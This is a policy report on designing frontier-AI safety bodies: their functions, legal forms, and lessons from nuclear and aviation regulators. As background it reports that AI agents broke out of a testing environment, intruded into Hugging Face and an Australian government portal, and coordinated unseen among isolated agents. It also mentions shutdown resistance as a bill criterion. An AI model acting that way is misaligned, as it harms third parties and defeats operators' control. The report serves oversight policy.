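# How to organise a dedicated frontier-AI safety body within general digital or AI legislation

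## What a frontier-AI safety body does and where the existing ones stand in law

A frontier-AI safety body is a public organisation, or a unit inside one, whose main work is to evaluate, supervise or investigate severe risks from the most capable AI models. Britain opened the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025). It became the template for institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore, according to *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI policies. The European Union set up its AI Office in January 2024. Australia announced an institute in late 2025 and, a year later, a regulator to work beside it.

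Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models can write software, answer questions about chemistry and plan a journey, unlike a program that only reads X-rays. The Australian government describes them as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A court would find that phrase hard to apply, and the cutting edge moves fast. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of cyber tasks these models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024. Drafters therefore usually rely on something they can count, such as the computation used to train a model, the money a developer spends on it, or the developer's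 revenue. Some try to describe the capability itself. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which two US legislators introduced in September 2026, lists among its criteria the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Deciding who should watch these models became urgent in the summer of 2026, when developers' own agents (AI systems that pursue a task for hours or days with little human involvement) entered outside systems without permission. Narayan told Parliament that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported cases of agents taking consequential actions that their operators had not intended. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI datasets, and into an Australian government site, and the second break-in put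 AI safety at the front of Australian politics (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*).

### The five functions

The British institute is best known for evaluating AI models. Testers give a model a set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and record how far it gets. The institute tests models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, before and after release. This work depends on access to the models, which developers may give voluntarily or because the law requires it.

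The United States has an executive order in force that provides for voluntary government review of frontier models, and a bill that would make review mandatory. In the order, issued on 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to build a framework in which developers may give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise licensing or preclearance, as MeriTalk notes in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under the American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November, developers would have to open their models to the National Security Agency for a 30-day review, which could be extended once by another 30 days. They could generally deploy a model only after acting on the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

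A body that writes standards defines good practice so that separate developers and testers follow the same methods. According to the US Department of Commerce, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helps industry develop voluntary standards. The EU AI Office leads the drafting of a code of practice for providers of general-purpose models and works with the European standards organisations, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). Such standards are not binding until a law or contract refers to them.

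Supervision has a different object. An evaluator examines a model, while a supervisor follows a company over months and years and checks whether it keeps to its obligations. The duties that Australia proposes show what there would be to follow. Frontier developers would have to

- maintain security controls through development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- admit independent evaluators;
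- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- respond when standards change.

Somebody has to read those frameworks, and somebody has to notice the incident report that never arrived.

When a company fails in such a duty, the regulator can usually fine it. The EU AI Office can impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a provider's global annual turnover. Stronger measures stop the activity itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, the US Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (quoted by Crowell & Moring). A British House of Commons committee wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a deployment, and suspend a service already running.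 The Society for Computers & Law summarises the committee's report in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

Incident investigation establishes what happened and why, so that it can be prevented from happening again. For this reason, some legislators keep it separate from punishment. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill of November 2026, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. The board would determine the causes of major incidents and recommend changes, but it could not make or enforce rules, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability on the basis of its findings (ExecutiveGov, *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). Its members would need a majority vote to open a case.

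One organisation need not do all of this. Under the Australian plan, the existing AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments and the new regulator would impose the penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Commons committee makes a similar division but adds ministers, who answer to Parliament and would decide which risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would hold the powers.

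### A body inside a general law

A safety body can have its own act, but more often it is covered by a few sections of a broader digital or AI statute, known in this field as a general law. Australia is moving towards the second approach. Its planned AI Standards legislation is also expected to set requirements for operators of large data centres, strengthen artists' rights and guide the responsible use of AI, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). In the US House, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have worked on a draft that would combine a legal basis for CAISI with a national research computing programme, monitoring of AI's effects on the workforce, and limits on what individual states may legislate, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

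Safety provisions in such a package pass or stall with the rest of it. By 1 December 2026 Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she co-authored, so that it would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not signed on, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A disagreement about state powers can thus delay model-safety rules that both sponsors want.

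Five legal terms recur whenever someone drafts these provisions.

A body has a statutory basis when an act of the legislature creates it or fixes its functions, so that only new legislation can remove them. For example, if an act obliges a town to run a library, the council cannot close it unless parliament changes the act. If the mayor merely decided to open a reading room, a later decision is enough to close it.

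Legal personality is the capacity to own property, employ staff, make contracts and go to court in one's own name. A unit inside a ministry lacks it, so the unit cannot sign a lease or sue in its own name, and the ministry has to sign for it.

A body's mandate is the set of objectives, functions and powers that the law gives it. For example, a parking warden may ticket a car on a double yellow line but may not stop a driver for speeding, even if the driving is dangerous.

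An appropriation is money that the legislature votes to give a body, usually for one year at a time. A levy is a compulsory charge on regulated companies that funds the regulator's general costs, so companies pay towards its work even when they don't benefit from it directly.

These attributes come separately. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, for instance, although no statute had established the centre.

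### Autonomy, coordination and visibility

This report assesses each design by its autonomy, coordination and visibility. Autonomy is the body's freedom to make decisions without instruction from a minister or anyone else. Coordination is its ability to act jointly with other authorities, such as the cybersecurity agency or the data-protection regulator. Visibility is how easily legislators and the public can see the body, its budget and its findings.

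Visibility within government and coordination with related policy work can conflict, as in Britain in July 2026. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, created only three years earlier, and moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists this among other transfers between departments. The institute became more visible. By the end of November it was briefing the prime minister on the risks of AI systems that build their successors, and he had asked it to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. If critics are right, the move also weakened coordination. One critic said in Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* that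 the old department had people working on supply chains, scientific research and regulation "under the same roof". The prediction was that a single minister could not bring this work back together, and nobody has yet measured the loss.

### The legal position in December 2026

Of the four existing bodies, only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to do anything. In the table, "parent department" means the ministry, commission or larger agency that a body is part of.

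| Body | Legal basis | Parent department | Binding powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision; no statute | Cabinet Office | None |
| EU AI Office | Commission Decision of 24 January 2024; enforcement tasks under the EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes: evaluations, warnings, fines |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government decision; no statute, bill pending | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Department of Commerce | None |
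| Australian AI Safety Institute | Government decision; no statute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None |
| Australian frontier-AI regulator (announced 10 November 2026) | None yet; bill due in early 2027 | Not yet announced | None yet; "significant penalties" planned |

Of the existing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute has changed most recently. Its official page now places it in the Cabinet Office, but it still works with developers by agreement. Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, according to a September 2026 article on the legal-news site Mondaq, and Britain had no comprehensive AI law under which anyone could have required it to. At the end of November, the prime minister asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's evaluations. A reporting duty may come through separate legislation, since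 ministers are considering how to have serious AI incidents and near misses reported under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

The European Commission created the EU AI Office by a decision, and the AI Act, which came into force some months later, gave it enforcement powers. The OECD describes the Office as the only authority competent to supervise providers of general-purpose models across the Union.

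CAISI works within NIST, according to *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, and its dealings with developers rest on voluntary agreements. Its name has also been provisional. It was the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put it into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and a recent item in NIST's news list appears to use another name, beginning "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards". Legislation to establish the centre had still not passed in late November, when House Republicans hoped to pass their bill before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, as Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

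The last two lines of the table cover Australia. Ministers announced the AI Safety Institute with a start date of early 2026, according to the AI Data & Analytics Network, and it remains a unit of the industry department. The government has only committed to creating the regulator and has published no draft bill. The regulator would work with the institute, monitor compliance and impose penalties, according to *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* (White, 2026). The open questions Piper Alderman lists include how the law will define a frontier AI company, what an independent evaluation must involve, which incidents a company must report and how quickly, and whether directors will personally face penalties.

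## Deciding whether a new body is needed and which functions it should hold

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and none of them deals with AI alone, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. A government in that position can ask its existing regulators to take on frontier AI, or it can set up a dedicated body. If it sets one up, it must decide which of the five functions (evaluation, standards, supervision, enforcement and incident investigation) to give it. Other industries have learned, usually after an accident, that some functions are performed badly when combined in one body.

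### Existing regulators or a dedicated body

British ministers prefer to have existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use, so that whoever oversees an activity also oversees the AI in it. For example, the medicines regulator looks at diagnostic software, and the financial regulators look at a bank's lending model. Explaining the government's position in the House of Lords on 4 June 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that AI has a wide range of applications and that the people who already regulate a sector understand its risks and competitive landscape (Hansard, 2026). In January the government had written to 19 regulators to ask how each would enable safe innovation with AI. Ministers gave much the same answer in July 2025 when asked about statutory powers for the AI Security Institute. They repeated it in July 2026 and added that they would act if they found gaps in the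 law (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The word "most" leaves room for an exception, and the government once planned to make one. Its 2024 programme for Parliament promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, as Lord Watson of Invergowrie reminded Lloyd in the June debate, but no bill followed. The case for such a bill is that a sector regulator becomes involved only when a hospital or a bank puts a system to work, but a model can do harm before anybody has bought it. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that in the July attack on Hugging Face, around 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anybody noticing, and 700 of them carried out the attack. Because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a testing environment, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK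 Lawmakers Play Catch Up* recounts, a sector regulator would have had no user to supervise.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has proposed a dedicated body in a private member's bill, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*. The November 2023 text would require ministers to create an AI Authority. The Authority would make sure that existing regulators take account of AI and do so consistently, look for gaps between their responsibilities, monitor risks across the economy and accredit independent auditors. Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to admit these auditors. The Authority's listed functions include no power to test a model or stop its release. Ministers could change the list, or dissolve the Authority, by regulations that both Houses approve. Holmes reintroduced his bill on 4 March 2025, and Westminster Brief's *Artificial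 Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows no stage after that.

*Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) calls for a cross-sector law based on common principles. Holmes worries that a citizen may meet AI in education, health, tax and benefits without any "guiding mind" behind the rules, and that some fields have no competent regulator. The Authority would mainly be a coordinator.

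His opponents objected to the breadth. Lord Markham doubted that one regulator could cover business, health, education, defence and the media. Lloyd said that in legal services, a single AI regulator would risk duplicating existing functions and creating uncertainty. Lord Harper wanted a short act that would oblige existing regulators to apply common principles. These are good arguments against an authority for all AI, but they apply much less to a small body that monitors a handful of developers, because no sector regulator does that work now. Harper and Markham praised the AI Security Institute in the same speeches where they rejected a single regulator.

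Lord Young of Acton raised an objection that does apply to the smaller body. He argued that Anthropic had voluntarily referred its Mythos model to the institute, which showed that companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first, and that compliance costs would favour large firms over newcomers. Watson had warned earlier in the debate that a more profit-driven company might behave differently. Anthropic's later decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from pre-release testing weakens Young's example. His point about newcomers depends on the legal threshold, because a rule that covers only the most expensive models exempts most start-ups.

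Academic writers have gone further and taken drug regulation as their model. A drug company must convince the regulator with trial results before it may sell a drug, so the burden of proof lies with the company. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that would keep the riskiest algorithms off the market until their makers had shown in trials that they were safe and effective. In 2024, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written on the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the analogy for frontier AI and found that it fits badly in several ways. A pill is a fixed product, whereas a developer keeps changing a model and other companies build on it. Drug trials look for harms to the patient who takes the pill, but harms from AI may spread to people who never used the model, and nobody can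 yet estimate how likely many of these harms are. Carpenter and Ezell expected better testing methods and experience with lighter rules to remove some of these difficulties.

If the law makes frontier AI subject to approval, a dedicated body is needed to review the evidence and decide whether to refuse an application. But a government can also create a body that evaluates and supervises without giving it a veto.

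British ministers may acquire powers over AI developers before they have decided who should use them. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that the state could not rely solely on companies to assess their own risks, and promised a specialist capability to respond to major incidents with AI agents (full statement in Narayan (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A week later the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with secondary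 legislation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says a new clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The dates suggest that the two articles describe the same clause. If so, both can be right, because ministers would decide its scope in the later regulations. The government rejects the idea of a single cyber regulator, which Lord Birt has proposed as an Office for Cyber Resilience, according to Mondaq.

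Australia changed its approach within four months. In July 2026 Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, promised to pursue AI safety through "every relevant agency and regulator", according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). In September the government learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June, and in November it announced a dedicated regulator. Neither country has yet produced evidence on which arrangement prevents more harm. A dedicated body is easier for a legislature to see and question, but existing regulators are better placed to coordinate with the sectors where harm occurs.

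### Promotion and safety

Governments that want a domestic AI industry have a reason to regulate it leniently, and a safety body that shares this goal will have the same reason. Nuclear power offers the clearest precedents.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and licensing its reactors. Doubts about combining these jobs peaked during a dispute over emergency cooling. Small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970 suggested that the backup water might not reach an overheating core, and public hearings in 1972 and 1973 exposed disagreement among the AEC's own experts. Walker and Wellock, who worked as historians for the agency's successor, recount in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2010) how the dispute strengthened the suspicion that the AEC cared more about building reactors than about making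 them safe. Congress abolished the AEC through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which gave licensing and regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research, development and weapons work to another agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

Congress foresaw that the new regulator might have to judge reactors without the people who understood them best, because the national laboratories went to the agency promoting nuclear power. The act therefore gave the regulator its own research office and required other federal agencies to do research for it on request, at the regulator's expense.

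Japan kept promotion and safety together for longer. From 2001 its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2011 Chubu Electric disclosed that the agency had asked it in 2007 to arrange friendly questions for a public meeting. After the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa. Its July 2012 report concluded that the agency and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. It also concluded that the agency had not made TEPCO act. The commission blamed collusion between government, regulators and TEPCO. It also found that the regulators lacked expertise, which a change of ministry would not fix. A separate cabinet-appointed inquiry likewise called for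 an independent regulator.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the agency in September 2012. It is a commission attached to the environment ministry, and its founding law restricts staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power. Without such a rule, officials could have kept expecting their next promotion from the industry ministry. In 2014 the Authority absorbed the organisation that had given its predecessor technical support, which brought more specialists in-house.

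The American change in aviation was smaller. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote air commerce as well as to keep it safe. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Everglades in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board, critics accused the FAA of having protected a growing airline. That October Congress rewrote the duty so that the FAA would encourage the *safety* of air commerce and treat safety as its highest priority. The legislators who settled the final text said they wanted to address public perceptions of a conflict and did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions. The same officials kept doing the same work, and two decades later the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX revived the charge that the FAA was too close to industry.

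None of these cases was an experiment. Both nuclear reforms changed staff, rules and leadership as well as organisational structure, so nobody can say how much the split itself improved safety. The cases do show that the conflict was real and that legislators found it easier to change wording than to reorganise.

Australia's present arrangement resembles Japan's in 2001 in one respect. Its AI Safety Institute sits in the industry department, and Information Age reports that the government is encouraging AI companies to train their models in the country, partly because it expects this to give it more "access and influence" with them. The institute has no power to license or punish, so the conflict between promoting the industry and overseeing it is milder. It would be more serious if the new regulator moved into the same department.

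### Investigators and regulators

An accident investigator sometimes has to conclude that the regulator was at fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board began work in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the aviation regulator, the FAA. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. The board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, but the FAA relied on the manufacturer to act voluntarily. In March 1974 a door of the same type failed on a Turkish Airlines flight near Paris, and 346 people died.

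Later that year Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act, which took the board out of the department from April 1975. Congress reasoned in the act that the board would have to examine accidents in industries that other agencies regulate, and that its conclusions might be critical of those agencies and their officials. No agency could do that properly, Congress wrote, unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the rest of government. The board cannot make rules, but it publishes recommendations, and the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days. Courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in suits for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information.

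Congress could repeat the 1967 arrangement with AI. The ROOT CAUSE Act would place its investigations board inside CISA, which advises companies on defending against cyberattacks, and an investigation might find that CISA's own advice was wrong. The incident capability that Narayan promised in October would have a different job, which is to contain emergencies as they happen. If the same team also had to explain an emergency afterwards, it would be judging its own response.

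However, a standing investigator needs enough work to keep its skills. Aviation provides that work because incidents happen every week. If serious AI incidents stay rare, a government may do better to borrow specialists for each case and keep only a small permanent secretariat.

### Evaluators and enforcers

Australia plans to separate technical evaluation from enforcement. Ministers created the AI Safety Institute to evaluate emerging capabilities, share information and support timely action (Ayres and Charlton, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*). The new regulator would handle penalties.

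The argument for dividing the work is that developers can be more open with a tester who cannot fine them. The British institute has no power to punish, but Lloyd told the Lords in June that it had tested over 30 models and that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards after its findings. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI wants evaluators to have deeper access. Its final report proposed embedding them with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also recommended that regulators should not be able to base penalties on information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, though regulators could still investigate on their own and penalise what they found. The government has accepted a recommendation to explore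 such protections but did not mention them when it announced the regulator, as Piper Alderman pointed out.

The argument against separating the evaluator from the regulator is that the organisation with the expertise may lack the power to act on it. An evaluator without powers depends on being invited, and the case of Mythos 5.1 shows that it may not be. A regulator without specialists has to trust the evaluator's assessment and then defend it in court. Both organisations will also recruit from the same small group of people. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked "Where are those people in the plan?" in response to the government's announcement.

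The EU combines evaluation and enforcement in its AI Office. This avoids a handover between bodies, but gives developers reason to treat every technical question as the start of a prosecution. As a compromise, the regulator could hold the legal right to demand access and let a separate evaluator use it. The regulator would penalise a developer for refusing access, but a problematic test result would first lead to a discussion with the developer.

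### What separation costs

An agency that combines safety with other goals might neglect safety. Eric Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), a law review article, argues that an agency whose goals conflict will systematically underperform on those that are harder to measure or further from its main mission. For example, a forest service that has to sell timber and protect wildlife may neglect the wildlife, because timber is easy to count and few people notice a slow decline in owls. The same reasoning applies to an AI agency, which can report the investment it attracted every quarter but can hardly report catastrophes that did not happen. One remedy is to divide the agency, although Biber warned that the conflict then continues between agencies. Another is to leave the goals together and give a second agency the right to comment on decisions or block them.

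Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017) gives reasons for caution about splitting functions between agencies. Carrigan studied the US Minerals Management Service, which leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected royalties from them and oversaw the safety of their rigs. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 workers, commentators blamed this combination of functions, and the government broke the service up. Carrigan compared agencies across the federal government and then reconstructed the history of this one. He found that agencies with combined mandates do not always perform worse. The service's royalty offices had worked largely apart from those that oversaw drilling, and Congress and successive presidents had wanted more offshore oil, which would have put pressure on any regulator. Where two tasks depend on each other, dividing them can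 lose more in coordination than it gains in clarity of purpose.

Later events partly support his view. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the restructuring of the new offshore safety bureau had not addressed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

Biber and Carrigan disagree less than their titles suggest. Biber explains why an agency with a measurable goal and a vague one neglects the vague one, and Carrigan shows that this depends on whether the same people do both jobs and on what politicians ask of them. For frontier AI, this favours separating promotion from safety, since an official who attracts investment needs little of an evaluator's knowledge. But separating evaluation from supervision would hinder daily work, because a supervisor reading a developer's safety framework wants to know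 what the testers have just found, and a tester wants to know which safeguards the company has promised.

### Public bodies and private assessors

Even a function that belongs to the safety body does not have to be done by its own staff. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, asked who should test advanced AI and looked for the answer in nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European. Their cases were:

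- airworthiness certification of civil aircraft;
- approval of medical software;
- authorisation of radio devices;
- audits of company accounts;
- risk ratings of securities;
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants, in power grids and at defence contractors (three cases);
- audits of large online platforms under EU law.

For each regime, they recorded who develops the test, who collects the evidence and who judges it. They then rated each industry as low, medium or high on seven conditions. Four of these, which they group as "criticality", are the uncertainty of the risks, the potential harm to outsiders, the cost of verifying a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. The other three are market concentration, the rarity of the skills and public attention. They used measurable stand-ins where they could, such as auditors' salaries for the rarity of the skills.

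On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43 and medical software 2.29. Accounting and radio devices had the lowest average, at 1.43. Public bodies did more of the auditing in industries with high criticality and concentrated markets. In aviation, they take a large part in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

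Depending on the assumptions, advanced AI scored between 1.7, just above securities ratings, and 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. This range is too wide to settle how far public bodies should be involved in testing AI, and the recommendations apply only to governments that consider the risks severe and poorly understood. For those governments, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in tests that concern critical risks, use sensitive information or need full or partial access to a model's internal workings (white-box or grey-box access). Private auditors under public oversight could handle audits of a company's governance, most security audits and black-box tests, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Some US bills would give private assessors a formal role as independent verification organisations.

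A private auditor that the developer selects and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again. The study therefore distinguishes such firms from publicly appointed auditors, which a public body selects, and describes publicly appointed auditors as suitable even for some critical tests.

Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the nine regimes caught more dangerous products than a different regime would have. They assumed that a regime works when the type of auditor suits the conditions, and they left enforcement out. Their study carefully describes how governments have divided auditing between public bodies and private auditors, and it includes one finding that a drafter can use. In aviation, healthcare and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies learned through continued access, wrote more standardised guidelines and over time let private auditors take on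 more of the work. A statute that permanently fixed the division between public and private auditors would prevent that shift.

### Assigning the five functions

A drafter can take each function in turn and put five questions to it.

1. Does an existing authority already have legal power over developers, access to their models and staff who understand them? If it has all three, leave the function there. If it lacks only one, an amendment may be cheaper than a new body.
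2. Does that authority also have the job of attracting or promoting AI companies? If so, move the function to another organisation. A reworded duty, as at the FAA in 1996, leaves the same people with the same incentives.
3. Might the authority have to judge its own earlier decisions? This question matters most for incident investigation.
4. Does the work require internal access, secret information or judgement about risks that nobody can yet measure? If it does, public staff or publicly appointed specialists should do it. Accredited private assessors can do the rest.
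5. What will the holder of this function need to learn from the others? The duty to share it belongs in the same bill, as Congress recognised when it gave the nuclear regulator a claim on other agencies' research.

The answer to the fifth question can reverse an earlier one. If staff working on two functions need each other's information every day and the country has only a few dozen specialists, one body with separate teams will probably do better than two bodies with half the specialists each. For a country with several frontier developers in its market but few based there, the answers are roughly as follows.

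| Function | Who should hold it | Part for private assessors | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Safety body | Black-box tests under public oversight | Tests become standardised, or the number of developers grows |
| Standards | Safety body, with other regulators consulted | Contribute methods and experience | An existing standards organisation has the expertise |
| Supervision | Safety body, or a regulator with guaranteed access to its findings | Audits of governance and most security systems | A sector regulator already has power over developers |
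| Enforcement | A regulator with no duty to promote AI | None | Specialists are too few for two organisations |
| Incident investigation | A board outside both the regulator and the emergency responders | Technical help in single cases | Serious incidents are too rare to keep a permanent staff busy |

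## Choosing the legal form

After deciding what a safety body should do, a government has to choose its legal form. For each form, a drafter needs to know who employs the staff, who signs decisions, whom a company sues to challenge a decision, and what it would take to abolish the body. Nearly all existing bodies take one of five forms: a unit in a ministry, an executive agency, a protected division of a general regulator, an office-holder who relies on another body's staff, or a separate statutory body.

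### A unit in a ministry

Britain's AI Security Institute is a team in the Cabinet Office, which employs its staff. A company with a legal complaint about the institute's conduct would have to sue the government. The institute describes itself as a research organisation, which is accurate because it makes no decisions that bind developers.

Ministers can reshape a unit like this with an announcement. When the institute opened, its stated goal covered all risks, from bias and misinformation to a loss of human control, as Jackson (2025) recounts in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Fifteen months later, in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave it its present name at a security conference in Munich, and the government added that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name, the narrower remit and the later move to the Cabinet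 Office all went ahead without an act of Parliament. Kyle had also told technology executives that a coming AI bill would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which runs its own affairs outside the ministry. That change depended on Parliament passing the bill, which never appeared.

The EU AI Office is also a unit, but the law around it is different. The European Commission's *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) made the Office part of the Commission's digital policy department, DG CONNECT, and subject to that department's annual management plan. The department supplied existing officials, and an EU spending programme funds the Office's operations. The decision took effect four weeks after its adoption.

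The European Commission holds the AI Office's enforcement powers. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to fine, as the Commission's *European AI Office* page makes clear, although the OECD attributes that power to the Office. The 2024 text of the Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. In practice, the Office gathers evidence and prepares a decision, the Commission adopts it, and a developer who contests a fine sues the Commission before the EU courts.

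The Commission would keep every power in the Act if it dissolved the Office, though it would have to find other staff to use them. Britain has no legal powers over developers, so none would remain if it closed its institute. A drafter who cannot get a separate body through the legislature can therefore still achieve something by writing the powers into statute, giving them to the minister and letting a unit exercise them. Changing those powers then requires legislation. When the EU revised the AI Office's competences in its 2026 omnibus of AI Act amendments, the change needed the approval of the European Parliament, which voted 423 to 57 in favour, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

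The drawback is that a unit shares its parent's other goals. Under the 2024 decision, the AI Office must also promote innovation and contribute to the EU's competitiveness, so it both oversees and promotes AI, two jobs that the US Congress separated for nuclear power. Of the Office's more than 140 staff, just over 40 work in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Other units deal with robotics, innovation policy and health.

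### An executive agency

A British executive agency is part of a ministry and has no legal personality, but it has its own name, chief executive and accounts. A framework document sets out what the ministry expects of it. The government began creating these agencies in 1988 to separate running services from making policy.

One of them, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), decides which medicines companies may sell in Britain. Its staff are civil servants of the health department. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 give the power to license medicines to health ministers, as the "licensing authority", and MHRA officials exercise it in their name. Courts have accepted that officials may use ministers' powers in this way since 1943, when a food manufacturer called Carltona complained that an official, not the minister, had decided to requisition its factory. The Court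 of Appeal held that the official's decision was legally the minister's, because no minister could take every decision personally and the minister answered to Parliament for all of them. A company that challenges the refusal of a licence is therefore challenging a decision of the ministers.

Ministers normally leave licensing to the specialists, so the distinction rarely matters. It became visible on 2 December 2020, when the government announced that it had *accepted the agency's recommendation* to approve the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine.

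A minister can close an executive agency without an act of Parliament. In August 2020, during the pandemic, the health secretary announced that he would replace Public Health England, the executive agency responsible for controlling infectious diseases, and it closed the following year.

This form would give a frontier-AI evaluator published accounts and a chief executive who answers publicly for results, but a minister could still overrule the evaluator. The term has a different meaning in the EU, where executive agencies manage spending programmes and cannot enforce rules against companies (Zenner and Koomen, 2026, *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*).

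### A protected division of a general regulator

A legislature can place the safety body inside an existing regulator and use the statute to protect its objectives and its decision-makers. Britain supervises its banks and insurers this way. The Prudential Regulation Authority began work in 2013 as a subsidiary of the Bank of England. Parliament later abolished the subsidiary, and since 2017 the Authority has legally been the Bank itself. However, the Bank must exercise these powers through a Prudential Regulation Committee, which has members from outside the Bank and objectives fixed by statute. The Bank employs the supervisors and is the defendant if an insurer sues. The governor cannot move the committee's decisions to another part of the Bank unless Parliament changes the law.

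Without such provisions, a division depends on the goodwill of its host. From 2011 to 2014, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation was an agency of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, only by administrative arrangement, and the Executive kept the legal responsibility. The competition authority's Digital Markets Unit also started without powers of its own.

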